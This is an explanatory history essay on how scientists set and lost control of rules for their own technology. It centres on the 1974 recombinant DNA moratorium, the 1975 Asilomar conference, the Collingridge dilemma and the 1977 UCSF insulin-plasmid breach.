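# When Scientists Lost the Power to Set Rules for Their Own Technology: Recombinant DNA, Gain-of-Function Research, Germline Editing, Nanotechnology and AI

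## What does it mean for scientists to set the rules for their own technology?

Scientific self-governance means that researchers write and uphold the rules for their own work without a statute compelling them. In the best-known example, a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide in July 1974 to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They had no legal power to stop anyone. The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this moratorium as universally observed. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) says more cautiously that biologists kept to it as far as anyone can know. Scientists in other fields have since tried something similar with less success. Governments replaced some of their agreements, individual researchers ignored others, and later developments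 made the rest obsolete. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) argues that the 1970s prove self-regulation feasible, but that nobody has since matched those biologists' openness to outsiders.

Most of the record concerns four technologies. The 1974 experiments concerned recombinant DNA. As *DNA cloning* (Cohen 2013) explains, researchers make it by cutting DNA into fragments with enzymes, linking a fragment to a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that copies itself) and putting the result into bacteria. Gain-of-function research here means experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the disputed example of work intended to let highly lethal influenza viruses pass between mammals. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that children can inherit the change.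 Nanotechnology can mean either molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable machines, or the very fine-grained materials that companies already sell.

### Norm-setting windows

A norm-setting window is the period in which a research community can agree on limits for its technology that nearly everyone able to use it will follow. The window stays open only while three conditions hold at the same time.

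Scientists can set rules for their own technology only if someone can identify the people able to do the work and gather them, or at least write to them all. Biologists could do this in 1973. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that 143 scientists attended the June meeting where news of the new technique spread, 114 of them from the United States and only eight from private industry. When some of them wanted to send a public letter of concern, the organizers mailed a draft to every participant. By contrast, *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as weakly defined technologies, single names for a shifting collection of methods and aims. It argues that rules aimed at such a name cover too much or too little. The same vagueness makes it hard to say who would have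 to attend a meeting to set the rules.

The community also needs a way to make unwilling members comply, because even a small field contains people who would go ahead anyway. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists who requested plasmids before the moratorium were planning the same tumor-virus experiment that Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the 1974 appeal, had already given up as too risky.

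Finally, outside bodies must accept the community's rules as good enough. Sundaram distinguishes between being "an authority" on a subject and being "in authority" over it. Scientists are usually only "an authority", and they set rules for as long as those who hold formal power let them. In 1974, institutions actively backed the biologists. Peterson recounts that the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their recommendations, and Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments they had named.

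### The levers and whom they reach

Funding was the biologists' most dependable means of enforcing their rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from a laboratory that broke the rules. But NIH had no statutory power to regulate anyone, as Peterson points out. It could enforce the rules only on its own employees and the holders of its grants and contracts, not on companies spending their own money. It had too few staff to check even on the people it covered, so it relied on university committees. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues more optimistically that the decisions of public agencies persuade others to follow even where private funding is substantial. But persuasion is much weaker than withholding a grant, and by 2023 Sundaram could describe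 business and the military as the dominant funders and performers of research.

Scientists who depend on grants from NIH, a government agency, to enforce their rules are using government power. This still counts as self-governance while researchers write the rules and the agency backs them, but not once officials decide what the rules should be.

Journals and conferences can refuse work that breaks a rule, which affects anyone whose career depends on publishing, whatever their country or source of funds. But editors see a manuscript only after the experiment is over, and refusal matters little to a firm that would rather keep its results secret. Organizers can also make milder demands. From 2020, the Neural Information Processing Systems Conference, a leading AI meeting, required authors to add a statement on the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work. Sundaram counts this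 as a step toward community governance, though it required only disclosure and did not forbid any research.

Control of materials can be much stricter. For almost a year before the 1974 appeal, biologists who wanted to copy foreign DNA in the gut bacterium *E. coli* had only one plasmid known to be suitable, pSC101. A memo of 27 August 1974, *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments*, lists the conditions its writer, evidently the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen, set for sharing it. Recipients had to state that they would not use it to put DNA from viruses that cause cancer or human disease into bacteria. They also agreed not to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature, and not to pass the plasmid on to other laboratories. The writer knew of no breach, but conceded that he could do nothing about one after he had sent the plasmid out. He was not neutral, since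 he wanted his reader to tell people in England that scientists were already policing themselves.

A commercial supplier adopted the same method that summer. Peterson describes a shipment of restriction enzymes, the proteins that cut DNA, which arrived at the biologist Maxine Singer's laboratory with a printed notice that the buyer must not use them for the experiments under moratorium. Whoever controls a scarce material can set conditions for everyone who needs it, including companies and foreign laboratories, so this lever has the widest reach. It is probably also the shortest-lived, because it stops working once there is a second source.

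The remaining lever is professional standing, because researchers need the good opinion of other researchers for jobs, invitations and collaborations. In *DNA Biohazards*, a memo to the director of NIH, Lederberg (1974), another Stanford geneticist, objected to describing self-regulation as something new. He argued that science had always worked under "social sanctions of many, many kinds", which most scientists had absorbed so thoroughly that they complied without fuss. He feared that careless claims of novelty would bring much stricter controls from outside. Disapproval works best among people who know one another and want to stay in the group. Someone whose rewards come from investors or a ministry can tolerate it. New groups can create similar pressure among their own members. Sundaram studied do-it-yourself biologists, who work outside traditional institutions, and found that many of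 their shared laboratories make a code of ethics a condition of membership, though this does not constrain people who work alone.

### How a window closes

Researchers can lose control of the rules in three ways: another body, usually a government, takes over writing them; someone evades a rule and faces no penalty from the community; or the community itself drops a rule. The window for self-regulation closes on the date of the first documented event of any of these kinds, and the same test applies to every technology.

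Some events that look like endings do not meet the test. If someone breaches a rule and then loses a grant, a post or access to materials, the window stays open because the penalty has worked. A bill that never passes does not close it either. Revision is harder to judge. The NIH guidelines that followed the moratorium included a provision for amending them as experience grew, and a community that loosens a rule on new evidence is still using its power if its members obey the looser version. If it abandons the rule without replacing it, the window has closed, even if the reason was good. The closing date therefore doesn't show whether anyone acted well or badly, and scientists who give up a rule because the feared hazard turned out to be small may have lost nothing worth keeping.

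The test is also biased towards dating the end of a window too late, because secret evasion leaves no document. Sundaram cautions that people kept the moratorium as far as anyone can know, and the same caution applies to every case of apparent compliance.

### Three suspected causes

Commercialization is the arrival of patents, companies and investors whose returns depend on the work going ahead. Evidence that it undermined a rule would be a firm, or a researcher with a financial stake, breaking the rule or lobbying to remove it under pressure from competitors. Evidence against this would be a rule that failed before any money arrived, or one that held afterwards. The presence of commercial interests alone proves little. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974,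 during the moratorium, which continued after the filing. Stanford presented the patent as a way to police safety. Yi finds little evidence that it did so, and points to a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco that broke the safety rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

Diffusion is the spread of skill, materials or information to people outside the community that agreed the rule. It probably explains a breach if the person who broke the rule had learned from published methods, bought supplies on the open market and did not depend on the community. If that person had attended the community's meetings or lived on its grants, the explanation must lie elsewhere, perhaps in a means of enforcement that nobody used. Some caution is needed because skill can also spread to newcomers who then adopt their own rules, as in do-it-yourself biology.

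State interest is a government's wish to control, promote or restrict a technology for its own security, economic or political ends. This cause is the easiest to confirm by accident, because governments are the bodies most likely to take over rule-making. If every takeover counts as proof of state interest, the claim is true by definition. Better evidence would be records of officials acting for their own purposes, ideally before anyone had broken the scientists' rule. Evidence that officials stepped in only after the scientific community had failed to restrain a member, or had asked for help, would count against this explanation. A government's interest in a field also doesn't automatically displace the scientists. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares two events of early 1975: the conference at Asilomar, California, where individual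 scientists agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA work, and the entry into force a month later of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty among states. The two could coexist partly because the Asilomar organizers had kept biological warfare off their agenda.

These causes can also reinforce one another. A company that trains staff in a new technique spreads the skill, and a government that sees an industry forming gains a reason to protect it. When two causes are present together, the order of dated events is often the best evidence of which one was responsible, but it can mislead.

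### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard account of why people lose control of a technology. His best-known sentence, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, he continued, change has become slow and expensive. A young technology exists in few places and little depends on it, but its effects show up only after people have used it widely. By then they have built other things around it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point to other obstacles he described that later writers tend to skip, including competition between firms or nations, which fixes everyone's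 attention on a single path, and the dogmatism of experts who are attached to that path.

The argument implies that a well-informed rule is possible only between *K*, the date at which people know enough about a hazard to write a sensible rule, and *C*, the date after which they can no longer make others comply. On the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma, *K* always comes after *C*, so this interval does not exist.

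Scientists have an advantage because they tend to see a hazard first. In a 2008 essay, Berg stressed that scientists, not politicians or journalists, raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. For researchers, then, *K* comes early. They can also act before *K*. In 1974, biologists had no data showing harm or ruling it out, and they chose to halt a few named experiments. The halt mostly delayed their work, and they could lift it when they knew more. Collingridge similarly advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct.

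*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a reason to expect *C* to arrive as a technology leaves the laboratory. Research runs largely on public money and within small, tightly connected networks, so it is easier to halt than a product on sale, even though less is known about the risks at the research stage. This is a tendency and doesn't predict when *C* will arrive. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late".

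The strong version of the dilemma is also false, because entrenched technologies are sometimes brought under control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 because of tighter controls, in an industry about as entrenched as any. However, regulators did that. The scientists who invent a technology rarely have such means, so they can lose the chance to control it while a government still can.

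The main criticism of Collingridge is that he separates technology from society, treating society as an outside force that steers it. He replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side, a reply Genus and Stirling judge rather defensive. The criticism is a little unfair to him, but it matters here because scientists who set rules for themselves are part of what they are trying to control. *C* depends partly on whom they train, what they patent and to whom they send plasmids, so two fields with equally powerful techniques could have windows of quite different lengths. Collingridge was also an unlikely advocate of self-governance. He thought scientific experts too optimistic, too technical and too ready to serve the large organizations that commissioned them, and he wanted decisions about technology to involve the people such experts usually leave out.

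## How did biologists come to write the rules for recombinant DNA?

Biologists wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA between 1971 and 1976, in a process that began when one researcher objected to another's experiment. Recombinant DNA is made by cutting DNA with enzymes and joining the fragments. DNA has two strands, whose chemical letters pair off, A with T and G with C. The enzyme EcoRI cuts both strands at staggered points wherever the sequence GAATTC occurs, so each fragment ends in a short single-stranded tail. That tail will pair with the tail on any other fragment that EcoRI has cut, whatever organism the DNA came from, and a second enzyme, ligase, seals the join. If one of the fragments is a plasmid, a loop of DNA that the enzyme has cut open, the joins close the loop again with the foreign DNA inside.

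Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, discovered these "sticky" ends in 1972, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of NIH. Earlier methods of joining DNA were cumbersome. The first dispute over safety concerned an experiment that Berg's laboratory had planned to do with those earlier methods.

### One postponed experiment

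In June 1971 Mertz took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described her project to the class. She planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to a plasmid and copy it in *E. coli*. Yi recounts that she told the others her group was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering". Robert Pollack, who taught the course, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He feared that bacteria carrying tumor virus genes might make people ill, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg to object. Millions of people had already been exposed to SV40 because it had contaminated some early polio vaccine. The available evidence showed no change in their cancer rates, but nobody had yet followed them up thoroughly.

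Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, reports that Berg at first dismissed the objection. After consulting colleagues, he postponed putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, and he never did it. His restraint was genuine, but he continued his main line of work, which was moving bacterial genes into SV40. That work interested him more and helped him win a Nobel Prize in 1980.

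Berg's decision bound nobody else. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, had isolated hybrid viruses that contained SV40 genes and could reproduce on their own. That same year, he tried to get laboratories that requested samples to acknowledge the hazards and agree to certain precautions in writing. NIH took up the idea, but Fredrickson notes that a number of recipients broke the agreement. Recipients seem to have complied better with the conditions that Stanley Cohen later attached to his plasmid, perhaps because the leaders of the field soon endorsed similar limits in public.

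In January 1973 Berg helped arrange a meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses, held at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no case of a known virus causing human cancer. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

### From a conference vote to a moratorium

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, described how the enzyme EcoRI could be used to splice DNA from different sources. He and Stanley Cohen had used it to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs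 found about half an hour on the last morning, and a majority of those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences.

In the resulting letter, Singer and Söll wrote that nobody had yet established a hazard, but that prudence called for taking the possibility seriously. They suggested that the Academy set up a committee, but did not ask anyone to stop work. *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), a set of slides for a talk at NIH, reproduces the letter's text.

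The Academy passed the matter to its life sciences assembly, which asked Berg to take charge. On 17 April 1974 he gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), among them James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and David Baltimore, an MIT virologist. Since the Gordon Conference, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put toad DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria had made the matching RNA. Yi argues that this experiment increased alarm and commercial ambitions because it suggested that bacteria could be used to manufacture the products of animal genes. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, who was at the meeting, reportedly said that if the group had any guts it would tell people to leave such experiments alone.

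The group did so in an open letter that *Science* printed on 26 July 1974 over eleven signatures, including Cohen's and Boyer's. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those strains lacked; or making plasmids with combinations of resistance unknown in nature.
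- **Type 2:** linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to plasmids or to other viral DNA able to copy itself.

They also urged researchers to weigh any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would delay or end some worthwhile research.

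Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded to the letter by sending hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun and argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who studied epidemics of gut infection in London, was furious. *Nature* had dropped a word from its version of the letter, which made it look as if the Americans had banned his long-standing research. He complained in print about their pompous tone. Berg invited both men to the meeting.

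### The Asilomar conference of February 1975

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, again at Asilomar. Berg had the final say on who took part. Fredrickson counts about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. The participants included five Soviet scientists and a few people from companies such as Merck, General Electric and G.D. Searle. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened the meeting by telling the audience that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

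Three working groups had to assess the hazards in advance. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and bacterial viruses, produced a long report that sorted experiments into many classes, each with its own precautions. Some listeners found it oppressive. Joshua Lederberg worried that its recommendations would become legislation. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without imposing such restrictions, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

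Aaron Shatkin's group on animal viruses misunderstood its deadline and wrote its draft the night before the meeting opened. In two pages, the group mostly recommended the precautions that the National Cancer Institute already required for tumor viruses of moderate risk. Only Lewis dissented. He didn't want anyone to put animal-virus DNA into bacteria until safer plasmids or other carriers existed. A day later the group issued an amended, unanimous report that moved toward his position.

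The remaining group, under Donald Brown, dealt with DNA from animals and plants. It put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers copy random pieces of an organism's whole DNA, in the highest hazard class. One reason was that mammalian DNA might contain hidden viruses that infect people. This classification dismayed biologists who would have needed scarce high-security laboratories. It also exposed a problem that recurred throughout the meeting, because the experiments that seemed most dangerous were also the most likely to show whether the danger was real.

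On the second afternoon, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted an idea that eased the deadlock. Until then most discussion had been about physical containment, which means keeping organisms inside a room or cabinet. Brenner argued for biological containment as well, which meant weakening the bacteria, and the plasmids or viruses that carry DNA into them, so that they could not survive or spread outside the laboratory. Specialists on the bacterial virus lambda stayed up that night and had a design for a safer carrier by morning. If such designs worked, researchers could resume many experiments without waiting for new buildings, and an escape would be less dangerous.

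On the Wednesday evening a panel of lawyers addressed the scientists. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania said that the public would insist on a say through government and the law. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University discussed negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and suggested in passing that the US secretary of labor might have final authority over the scientists' rules. The audience returned to that possibility several times that evening. Fredrickson thought the session made the scientists more determined to finish writing the rules themselves.

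The organizers spent the night drafting a statement, and the participants had until noon to accept it. Berg had hoped to avoid repeated ballots, but Brenner asked for one on whether to end the pause and proceed with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Participants disputed the details until the lunch bell, and one protested that the organizers had "prostituted" his group's report. Berg then called for a show of hands on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg, voted against it. Participants therefore agreed much more widely on resuming work under containment than on how much containment each experiment needed.

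Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in June 1975. It matched the estimated risk of an experiment to one of four levels of containment.

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
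| Low | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; safety cabinets for transfers; air pressure kept below that outside; weakened bacteria and carriers | Putting random pieces of mammalian DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and carriers | Extending the drug resistance of the more virulent human pathogens |

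Berg and colleagues still ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing any culture of more than ten liters that could make a harmful product. They called the risk levels interim assignments, which scientists would revise up or down as they gained experience.

On 28 February, the day after the vote, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, based largely on the Asilomar discussions, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the hazard debates around Boston. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains the sequence using speech act theory, which treats some utterances as actions. On this account, the scientists at Asilomar made a promise about their own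 conduct that an agency with authority could turn into a rule. The blog goes too far in calling the result binding on the whole field, since it did not bind companies spending their own money.

### Why biologists complied

In 1975 only a handful of laboratories in the world could do recombinant DNA work, as Clark (2025) points out in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the "very tiny number of people" involved made it possible to keep things more or less under control. Many of them also depended on NIH, which had influence abroad because its grants supported some European laboratories, including that of François Jacob and Jacques Monod at the Pasteur Institute in Paris.

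The biologists also acted because they feared legislation. Baltimore told an MIT audience in 1974 that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too constricting. The quotation comes from GMWatch, a campaign site hostile to self-regulation, but it fits what happened at Asilomar, where the lawyers' warnings pushed the participants toward agreement.

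The moratorium was easy to accept because it covered only two types of experiment. The people who asked for it included those best placed to gain scientifically from breaking it, so a researcher who waited could expect rivals to wait too. The letter also gave a condition for ending the halt and proposed a date for a meeting to review it, so biologists had to hold off for only seven months. They probably would not have waited much longer, since Watson was already demanding an end to the halt by February.

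Baltimore mentions one known violation of the halt, in the Soviet Union, but gives no details. Cobb adds that the Soviet government had started FERMENT, a secret program that used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, even before the Asilomar meeting. Neither source shows that FERMENT carried out the deferred experiments during the halt. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and one spoke of an undivided scientific community, but grants and the good opinion of Western colleagues could hardly restrain a secret state program.

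### The case that scientists claimed too much power

Critics object that the biologists defined the problem so narrowly that only biologists seemed qualified to solve it. Baltimore recalls that the organizers put off two of the largest questions, the alteration of human genes and biological warfare. In his opening speech he called recombinant DNA possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that subject.

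Some participants tried to bring military uses back into the discussion. Novick's group had written that these were perhaps the greatest hazard, and wanted the conference to call for an international treaty against genetically altered microorganisms for military use. Cobb recounts that the organizers left this out of their draft. When participants asked why, Baltimore answered that the meeting was split, because some people thought the issue raised a question about the right of free inquiry. Berg offered a compromise sentence, which said there were experiments nobody should do with any containment then available but did not mention weapons.

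Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the more generous explanation that people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter. This does not fit well with Baltimore's opening words, or with the fact that he learned the treaty covered new kinds of biological weapon only when a US arms control official called him soon after Asilomar. The treaty's members did not formally confirm that it covered recombinant DNA until 1980.

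The 1975 meeting excluded human genetic engineering, which people outside the field were already discussing. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, cites a long 1973 magazine article that tried to calm fears about it. Students who heard Berg describe his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 argued until midnight about ethics and the control of human behavior. Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards, which were the subject of the 1975 meeting.

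The sharpest objection at the time came from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, by Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues, reached participants on the third morning. The signatories denied that molecular biologists were capable of "wisely regulating this development alone" and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. They knew the science, since Beckwith had led the first team to isolate a gene. The conference did not formally discuss the letter, and Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away. Nobody from the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, thought that a single left-wing scientist among 150 participants would have been a "set-up".

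Science for the People's March 1976 article *Gene Implantation* added that nearly everyone at the meeting was a research director. The complaint was fair even on the organizers' own narrow terms, because the technicians and students at the bench would be the first exposed if a dangerous organism escaped, and they had almost no say in what protection they needed. Brenner himself noticed that "pretty old people" did most of the talking.

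In *Taking responsibility*, an article in *Science*, the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's lasting legacy was its approach to self-regulation, more than any particular rule. When scientists govern themselves and then present the result as proof that they deserve trust, he argues, they may gain public acquiescence and freedom for a while, but they eventually create "reactive distrust". Fredrickson's account of about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and proposed laws after Asilomar is consistent with this but does not prove it. The scientists' own public warning might have alarmed people no matter who wrote the rules, and there is no comparable case in which the public took part from the start.

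### The defenders' reply

Baltimore defends the process mainly by its results. He concedes that the guidelines were too strict, and says that no danger has appeared in decades of experiments. He argues that because the guidelines were not law and scientists judged them, the authorities could relax them gradually as evidence came in, which benefited research on the genetics of cancer. He also credits the journalists at Asilomar with beginning to educate the public about DNA. His point about flexibility is good, since legislatures seldom revise technical rules quickly. The safety record is weaker evidence. Fredrickson, who admired the conference, warned against judging it by hazards that later failed to appear, because nobody there could have known the outcome. The safety record also does not show who was entitled to take the risk.

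A more practical defense is that a wider agenda might have produced no agreement. The participants barely settled the details of containment in three and a half days, and they were openly divided on weapons. This may excuse the limits of one conference, but it does not explain why the excluded subjects had no meeting of their own.

Some defenders now accept much of the criticism. Baltimore wrote in 2017 that today's questions about embryos and gene alteration are religious, ethical and moral, and that the public needs to be more involved in deciding them, though this is hard to arrange. Imperiale told Michigan Public that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

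### The 2025 meeting

The fiftieth-anniversary conference, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", took place at the same site in February 2025. Its organizers tried to correct these faults by bringing together more than 300 people, including social scientists, policymakers, artists and representatives of indigenous organizations, with 60 places set aside for younger participants. ISAAA AfriCenter notes that participants from Africa, absent in 1975, attended this time. The conference covered five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells, releasing engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and framing biotechnology's future.

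Over the next three months, groups of participants drafted separate "entreaties", or urgent requests for engagement, rather than a single statement. The organizers published each one that at least 10% of the attendees endorsed. The 27 entreaties included a condemnation of biological weapons, the subject that Baltimore had ruled out half a century earlier.

Making Science Public praises the openness to disagreement but finds the outcome weaker than in 1975. The scientists then accepted limits on their own work, which gave NIH something to ratify. The signatories of an entreaty ask other people to act but commit to nothing themselves, so regulators have no commitment to turn into a rule. The comparison is accurate, but a stricter text might not have achieved much more, because tools for altering DNA are now cheap and widespread, and no meeting of 300 people could speak for everyone who has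 them. According to Rice University, participants discussed a recent example. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates DNA sequences, had left the known viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

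## When did biologists stop controlling the rules for recombinant DNA, and why?

Biologists lost sole control of the rules for recombinant DNA in stages, between February 1977 and December 1978. In early February 1977, researchers in San Francisco kept working with bacteria they had made in violation of the rules, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own rules. In late 1978, a cabinet secretary changed the membership of the committee that advised NIH. By then, many scientists thought the hazards were much smaller than they had feared, and a company had used bacteria to make human insulin. Historians and participants disagree about which of these developments did the most to loosen the rules.

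| Date | Strand | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | Commerce | Stanford applies for a patent on the basic techniques |
| April 1976 | Commerce | Herbert Boyer and Robert Swanson found Genentech |
| June–July 1976 | Government | NIH issues its guidelines; Cambridge holds public hearings |
| January–March 1977 | Commerce | Researchers in San Francisco use an uncertified plasmid |
| 7 February 1977 | Government | Cambridge passes its ordinance |
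| June 1977 | Evidence | Specialists discuss the hazards at Falmouth, Massachusetts |
| Mid-1978 | Government | Congress stops trying to pass a law |
| September 1978 | Commerce | Genentech announces human insulin made in bacteria |
| December 1978 | Evidence, government | NIH relaxes the guidelines and widens its advisory committee |
| 1980 | Commerce | The Supreme Court allows patents on living organisms; Congress passes the Bayh-Dole Act |
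| June 1986 | Government | The White House divides oversight among several agencies |

### Who had to obey the guidelines

Because NIH had no statutory power, the guidelines it issued in June 1976 bound its grantees but not private companies. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded. According to *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects, whoever paid for them. Otherwise, NIH could suspend or end its grants.

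Two agencies at first kept some discretion over how they applied the guidelines. The Department of Defense reserved the right to depart from them for reasons of national security, although it had no recombinant DNA projects at the time. It had dropped this exception by late 1980. The National Science Foundation wanted to interpret the guidelines for itself. It once relied on an ambiguous sentence in them to fund an experiment with a species of yeast that NIH had not certified, and NIH then rewrote the sentence.

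In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies also reviewed existing laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous cargo and communicable disease to see whether they could cover everyone doing recombinant DNA research. It concluded that no combination of these laws would clearly cover all such research and that companies could challenge a broad interpretation in court, so full coverage would require a new law.

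### A patent filed during the moratorium

Commercial interest in recombinant DNA began shortly before the moratorium of July 1974. That spring *The New York Times* reported the experiment in which bacteria had copied toad DNA, and said bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who managed licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached Stanley Cohen. Cohen hesitated, but accepted the argument that universities should not leave all the profits of their research to private industry. Yi reports that Cohen filed a description of the invention with Stanford on 24 June 1974, a month before *Science* printed the letter in which he and Boyer asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Stanford applied for the patent in November, just before the legal deadline.

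For the patent application, Stanford's lawyer asked the other scientists named on the relevant papers to sign statements that they were not inventors. John Morrow and Robert Helling refused, and Morrow asked how anyone could patent methods developed mainly with NIH money. On 10 February 1975, two weeks before the Asilomar conference, Reimers recorded a discussion of how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". The university considered abandoning the application. Berg worried that publicity about it would distract people from safety. Most people at Asilomar did not know about the application. Helling asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen would not discuss it.

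When scientists criticized the patent at a meeting at MIT in June 1976, Cohen answered that Stanford would license it only to companies that followed the NIH guidelines. This could have extended the rules to companies that NIH could not reach, but Stanford had no patent to license until December 1980, and by then NIH had removed most of the restrictions. The patent gave Stanford a financial interest in the technique but no power over safety when people were most worried.

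Applying for a patent broke none of the scientists' rules. The first known breach came from the competition to copy the gene for insulin.

### The insulin race

In April 1976 Boyer founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. The firm soon raised $100,000 from investors and spent it on insulin research in Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Howard Goodman's laboratory at the same university and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard were also pursuing the insulin gene.

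Researchers could copy DNA only in plasmids that NIH had certified. In mid-January 1977 RAC provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the director of NIH still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in Goodman's laboratory for about six months, heard about the approval third-hand and thought it meant he could use the plasmid. He put the rat insulin gene into pBR322. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid for the rat growth hormone gene.

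Cook-Deegan reports in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. He carried on, and by 2 March had confirmed that he had the insulin gene. On 19 March, after the head of his department had consulted an NIH official, he destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. The laboratory's leaders announced their success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when *Science* reported it on 30 September.

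The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the San Francisco group had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer with similar experiments. Some later suspected that the San Francisco group had not used the plasmid described in its published work. The university and NIH each investigated and took no further action, but in December 1995 a federal judge in a patent case questioned their findings.

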